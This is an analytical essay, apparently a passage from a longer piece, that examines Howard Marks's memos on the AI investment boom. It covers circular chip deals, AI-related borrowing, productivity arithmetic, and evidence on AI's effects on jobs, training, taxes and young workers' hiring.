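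Marks allows ten years for judging AI infrastructure, which may be right for the boom as a whole and for buildings and power lines. But investors should be able to tell sooner whether the chips bought in 2026 were profitable, because their owners will probably have replaced them at least once by 2036.

### Circular deals

In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid far more optical fiber than anyone needed. Some sold network capacity to each other so that both could report profits, although neither had gained an outside customer. Equipment makers also lent network operators the money to buy their equipment. Marks sees a resemblance in some AI deals. Nvidia announced that it would invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which buys or leases Nvidia's chips. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2025 that 15% of Nvidia's 2026 sales would come from deals that critics call circular.

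Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a start-up, which spends it all on the chipmaker's chips. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, the chipmaker reports sales of $10 billion and a profit of $7 billion. But it now has $3 billion less cash than before and a stake in the start-up. If the start-up finds customers, that stake may be worth more than $10 billion. If the start-up fails, the chipmaker has to write off the stake, which turns its $7 billion profit into an overall loss of $3 billion.

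The deals are therefore not necessarily deceptive, but they tie the companies' fortunes together. OpenAI had promised to spend $1.4 trillion with other companies in the industry before it had made any profit, and it made clear that it had ways to back out. Marks wrote in February that the revenue must eventually come from users who pay for something of real value. He thought a growing share of it did, but did not know how much was still circular. In November he also asked whether some suppliers were in effect subsidizing their buyers to protect their market share.

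### The finances in late 2026

Marks also presents the optimists' case fairly. They point out that AI products are already in heavy demand, that the biggest AI companies have real profits from other businesses, and that new shares aren't doubling in price on their first day as they did in 1999. They also claimed a billion users in December 2025, although Marks's own figure two months later was about 400 million.

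The evidence of demand has become much stronger since then, and it shows that people who doubted anyone would pay for AI were wrong. In December 2025 Marks was impressed that Anthropic's coding product had reached sales of about $1 billion a year. By September 2026 the whole company's sales were running at around $65 billion a year, by Todd's figures.

Supporters also point to p/e ratios far below those of 2000, but these are less conclusive, because some technology profits now come from the AI boom itself. Alphabet and Amazon reported $151 billion in gains on their shareholdings in the second quarter of 2026, according to FactSet figures in 观点地产网's *橡树资本马克斯发表AI投资备忘录 全球AI债务发行已近6000亿美元* (2026). Most of the gains came from their stakes in Anthropic and in SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Investors now value the two companies more highly, and a fall in those valuations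 would cause losses. Analysts usually leave such gains out of their forecasts, so ratios based on forecasts may be sound, but a ratio based on reported earnings could look deceptively low.

Borrowing has changed the most since December 2025, when Marks wrote that companies had paid for most of their AI investment with their own cash. Companies worldwide had issued nearly $600 billion of AI-related debt in 2026 by November, according to Goldman Sachs figures in 网易. About $400 billion of it was issued in the American market for investment-grade bonds, which are sold by companies with good credit, and made up more than a fifth of new bonds in that market.

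Marks expects AI to need an average of about $1 trillion of new capital a year, much of it borrowed. If investors want a 10% return, each year's investment has to produce $100 billion in annual profit. That equals the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026. The comparison is harsh because it leaves out what Google, Microsoft and others earn from AI, and because revenue is growing very quickly. But for investors to earn that return, the growth has to continue for years and much of the revenue has to become profit.

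Cheaper loans are unlikely to help. According to 金融界, Marks told CNBC on 30 October that he expected interest rates to stay near their current level for the next few years. He also worries that the largest technology companies are so eager to borrow that they will pay almost any rate, which could make borrowing more expensive for everyone else, including governments.

Index funds expose their owners to AI through bonds as well as shares. By JPMorgan's count, 42 AI companies produced about two-thirds of the rise in the S&P 500 after January 2024. AI-related debt makes up about 12% of Bloomberg's main index of investment-grade American company bonds. An investor who tries to avoid an AI crash by moving money from a share fund to a bond fund that tracks this index is still lending some of that money to the companies building AI.

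## Productivity and jobs

Investors in AI will get their money back only if customers find it worth paying for, and much of what AI can save a business is labor. Marks discussed workers in a postscript to the December 2025 memo, which he said readers could skip because it had nothing to do with the markets, though it was important to him. A Barclays research note had just mentioned a Federal Reserve governor's remark that enthusiasm for AI shares had not yet led to new jobs. Marks found the remark odd because he expects AI to raise productivity, or output per hour worked, and so to eliminate jobs.

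Marks views AI "primarily as an incredible labor-saving device" and finds the outlook for employment "terrifying." He quotes Joe Davis, chief economist of the fund company Vanguard, who thinks that in about four out of five jobs, AI could save some 43% of the time people spend on their tasks. Marks expects AI to replace many entry-level workers, people who process paper, junior lawyers who search for precedents and, eventually, people who drive for a living.

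Optimists reply to Marks that new jobs have always appeared after technological advances, and that AI will make the economy grow much faster. Marks hopes new jobs will appear this time too, but has trouble seeing where they would come from. He uses arithmetic to respond to the claim about growth.

### Hours, productivity and output

An economy's output equals the hours people work times their output per hour, so it can grow while people lose work. For example, if productivity rises 20% and hours fall 10%, output rises 8%, because 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08.

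Marks made the same argument in *The Winds of Change*, an Oaktree Capital memo from November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. The technology investor Cathie Wood had predicted that automation and AI would lift American GDP in 2035 to $40 trillion instead of $28 trillion, or 43% more output. But if productivity were also 60% higher than it would otherwise have been, people would work about 11% fewer hours to produce that output.

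Marks is right that growth doesn't guarantee jobs. But the equation is true by definition, so it can't show that hours will fall. When productivity rises 20%, hours fall only if output rises by less than that. If people buy 30% more, hours rise by about 8%. If workers save 43% of their time, Davis's figure, they do the old work in 57 hours instead of 100, which raises their output per hour by about 75%. Customers would then have to buy about 75% more of that work to keep everyone in the job busy. They might well buy that much more software, but probably not that many more tax returns.

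Marks also treats a cut in hours as a cut in workers. A 10% cut in hours could instead mean that everyone works 36 hours a week rather than 40, and weekly pay would stay the same if hourly pay rose 11%. In the 2021 memo he wrote that Henry Ford gave his workers Saturday and Sunday off in the early 1900s, partly because Ford thought people with free weekends would buy more cars.

In the postscript, Marks asks how people who have lost their jobs to AI could afford the additional goods. This is mainly a question about who gets the income, because the lost wages go to other people. If a company uses AI to cut $20 million from its wage bill and keeps its prices the same, the money goes to its owners and the AI seller. If it passes the savings on through lower prices, its customers have $20 million more to spend on other things. Somebody can still buy the goods, but it may not be the people who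 lost their jobs. Wealthy owners also tend to spend less of an extra dollar than workers do, so demand could weaken unless they invest the rest.

Employers' expectations partly support his worry. Genre and Parpais (2026) report a survey of some 7,000 French firms by the Banque de France, the country's central bank, early in the year. Over the next three years, the firms expected larger productivity gains and a moderate loss of jobs, but no significant fall in their selling prices. If they are right, customers will get little of the savings, though competition may still force the firms to cut prices.

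### Assistance and replacement

In the February 2026 memo, Marks reported Claude's view that the December postscript had been right in direction but too conservative. Claude compared earlier AI to a faster horse and agents to the automobile. It reasoned that a tool which helps a $200,000-a-year analyst work 20% faster is worth perhaps 20% of the analyst's salary, or $40,000 a year, and the company still needs the analyst. An agent that does a whole category of tasks from start to finish is worth everything the company pays for those tasks, so one that could do the analyst's entire job would be worth $200,000 a year. Claude therefore put the market for agents in the trillions of dollars.

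By this reasoning, the revenue AI companies hope for is the pay workers fear losing. But the old salary is only the most an employer would pay for the agent. If competition pushes the agent's price down to $5,000, the analyst will still have lost $200,000, but the AI company will collect only $5,000. An investor could therefore be right that AI will replace workers and still badly overestimate the revenue.

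Assistance and replacement are also less distinct than Claude made them. If six analysts each work 20% faster, five of them can do the work of all six, and the company may dismiss the sixth. An agent can also take over one task and still leave a person with plenty of others.

Agents matter more when demand grows. A company whose staff use AI as a tool has to hire more people when it gets enough new orders, but one whose agents do the whole job can run more agents instead. Cheaper goods and higher demand then create no jobs in that line of work, and displaced workers have to find work that AI can't do or that customers would rather have a person do.

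Marks's own evidence that AI will replace workers is thin. A manager of advertising copywriters told him AI could replace 80% of her staff, and he noted that Waymo's driverless cars already handled about a fifth of taxi trips in San Francisco. Both examples concern particular jobs, and machines have always replaced workers in particular jobs without permanently reducing total employment.

### Training, purpose and taxes

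Some of Marks's worries would remain even if the economy as a whole did well. He asks where experienced lawyers, analysts and doctors will come from if AI does the work of junior ones. Individual employers have little reason to solve this problem. A law firm that stops hiring juniors saves money now and can hope to recruit experienced lawyers from its rivals later, but if every firm does this, there will be nobody to recruit.

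Marks thinks people get much more from a job than pay, including self-respect, a structure for the day and the satisfaction of overcoming challenges. He worries about large numbers of people living idly on government checks, and notes that the loss of mining and manufacturing jobs correlates with opioid addiction and shorter lives. We can't tell from this correlation how much of the harm came from losing work and how much from losing income, because those communities lost both. A generous basic income would replace the lost pay, but nobody knows how much of the harm would remain.

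Marks expects governments to respond with a universal basic income, which he describes as checks for the millions who have no jobs. But a universal basic income goes to everyone, including people with jobs, so it would cost far more. Paying $12,000 a year to 10 million jobless people would cost $120 billion a year, while paying it to all of the roughly 270 million American adults would cost more than $3 trillion.

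Marks asks where the money to help people who lose their jobs would come from. Wenger (2026) reports in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, a brief for the research organization RAND, that taxes on labor supply two-thirds of US federal revenue. If those taxes brought in 10% less, the government would lose almost 7% of its revenue just as more people needed help. If the lost wages went to owners as profits, the government could tax those instead, but Congress would have to change the tax code, and the owners would probably resist.

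That resistance would also add to Marks's fears about politics. He expects people to blame a few highly educated billionaires on the coasts for technology that puts millions out of work, and thinks this would deepen political division and help demagogues.

On 20 September 2026, Marks called for a task force to study how AI will affect employment, according to 金融界. Wallstreetcn reported that he also wanted it to study taxes and government revenue, and that he asked whether AI can replace taxpayers if it can replace workers. He quoted his wife's remark that worrying is like bleeding in advance, and said people who can't change AI's course shouldn't let it dominate their lives.

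A different task force has since finished its work. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, ran it with Nvidia, which has an obvious interest in AI's spread. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026), the task force's final report makes 19 recommendations on subjects such as labor data, education, support for workers and the distribution of economic gains. The panel wants government, employers and others to design these measures or start carrying them out within 12 to 24 months if possible.

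### What the labor data show

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed group of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or help with, and compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with workers of the same age in the other three.

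Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment fell about 11% among young workers in jobs more exposed to AI and rose about 10% among those in less exposed jobs. Employment in the more exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group. That gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose about 6%.

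Employment of the whole age group fell only about 2%, so the 19% gap does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Firms mainly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more. The gap also widens when a graduate becomes an electrician instead of a programmer, because one group of occupations loses a worker and the other gains one, even though the graduate has a job either way.

Fortune (2026) reported that critics have blamed the gap on higher interest rates, remote work and earlier overhiring by technology companies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the gap when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allow for interest rates and remote work. The declines are largest where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, which a general slowdown in hiring wouldn't explain. But the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, the groups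 had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller difference. AI looks like a plausible cause of some of the gap, but nobody knows how much, and the researchers don't claim to have measured its effect.

French data look similar. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations where AI can most easily do or assist the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer people were leaving their jobs as well, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

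The fall in departures makes the fall in hiring harder to interpret. If ten people leave a firm of 100 each year, it has to hire ten to stay the same size. If only six leave, it hires six, and young people looking for a first job have four fewer openings. AI might be why the firm needs fewer newcomers, or its staff might be staying because they are nervous about the job market.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence that AI had displaced workers across the economy as a whole by June 2026. Employment rose 6% at the firms they studied, but that probably overstates the strength of the job market, since they included only firms that stayed in business throughout, and employment at those firms grew faster than in the country as a whole. Still, the kind of collapse in employment Marks fears would almost certainly show up in payroll records for millions of workers.

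These figures are of little use for predicting what more capable systems will do. French Treasury economists concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because the technology is too recent and firms still make only modest use of it. They also warned that some employers blame AI for layoffs they are making for other reasons. According to Claude, AI had not yet reached the level of agents in 2024, so the ADP data, which end in June 2026, cover at most 18 months of agents. Genre and Parpais report that 67% of firms with 20 or more employees in the French survey used generative AI, but only 31% of those users had seen productivity gains.

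The effect may not grow steadily either. If AI can do nine of a job's ten tasks, the employer still needs a person for the tenth. Since that person now gets far more done, the employer may even profit from hiring more people like them. Once AI can do the tenth task, the employer needs nobody, though data from the years before would have suggested that AI was good for employment in that job. But the last task may be much harder than the other nine, so rapid progress on those doesn't mean the job is about to disappear.

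### The optimists' replies

Farming is the optimists' best example. It employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today, yet the other 38% did not stay unemployed. In *The Winds of Change*, Marks described how workers displaced by tractors moved to the Midwest to build cars and household appliances. In February he conceded that it "isn't unreasonable" to expect the same again.

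He objects that technology companies can grow without hiring many people, that the jobs they do offer require more education than most displaced workers have, and that AI is spreading too fast for people to retrain. The last objection is strong. Farming's share of employment fell by less than half a percentage point a year on average, slowly enough for many farmers to work until they retired while their children chose other careers. AI agents add a further difficulty, because a system that takes over one kind of office work may soon be able to do the next kind too, whereas a tractor couldn't do the factory jobs that farm workers moved into.

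New jobs may therefore have to come from other kinds of demand. People who save money on goods and office services can spend more on care, lessons, repairs and travel. Marks's list of safer jobs starts with plumbers, electricians and masseurs, and he suggests that nurses may one day earn more than doctors because they do hands-on work. But if millions of former office workers try to enter these trades, they could push down pay, leaving many people worse off even if everyone has a job.

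The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan is more hopeful about the pace of change. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, although future jobs will be radically different and people will have to adapt a great deal. He thinks this is true even of AI that improves itself, a prospect he thinks people should take seriously.

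Marks ends the December postscript with an optimistic point, also from Davis. About 16 million baby boomers will retire by 2035, and AI might merely make up for their absence. They are roughly 9% of the American workforce, so their retirement would almost offset the 10% fall in hours in the earlier example. But young people will be joining the workforce throughout those years, and employers now seem reluctant to hire them. Retirees also leave jobs, such as nursing, that a displaced copywriter can't simply take over. Their retirement will make the adjustment easier, but it won't free up 16 million jobs for people whom AI replaces.

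### His uncertainty and his fear

Marks has said repeatedly that nobody can predict AI's effects. But his question in the postscript, "How can employment not decline?", sounds like a forecast.

Marks could be unsure how far and how fast employment will fall and still be confident that it will fall. But economists disagree about whether it will, because AI can both replace workers and increase the demand for them. Marks is confident mainly because he can't imagine the new jobs, which is weak evidence, since hardly anyone in 1900 could have imagined a web designer. He also argues that AI will take on tasks nobody has thought of. If people can't foresee those tasks, they probably can't foresee the new work AI will create for humans either.

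A fairer reading of the postscript is that Marks is expressing a worry he wants someone to refute. He ends his list of fears by asking, "Will the optimists please explain why I'm wrong?" In February he admitted that nobody can prove new jobs won't appear, and that his own failure to imagine them doesn't mean they won't. A worry also needs less evidence than a forecast. People insure their houses without predicting a fire, and even a 10% chance of mass joblessness would be a good reason to set up the task force Marks wants. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) similarly argues that uncertainty about the pace and scale of job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers now.

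His challenge is still hard on optimists, who would have to describe jobs that don't exist yet. He gives no date or figure that would persuade him he was wrong, and he has held the same fear for five years without widespread job losses. The ADP data suggest two signs to watch for: the hiring gap spreading from people in their early twenties to experienced workers, and total employment falling in the most exposed occupations. By June 2026 neither had happened, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations was about 4% higher than when ChatGPT came out.
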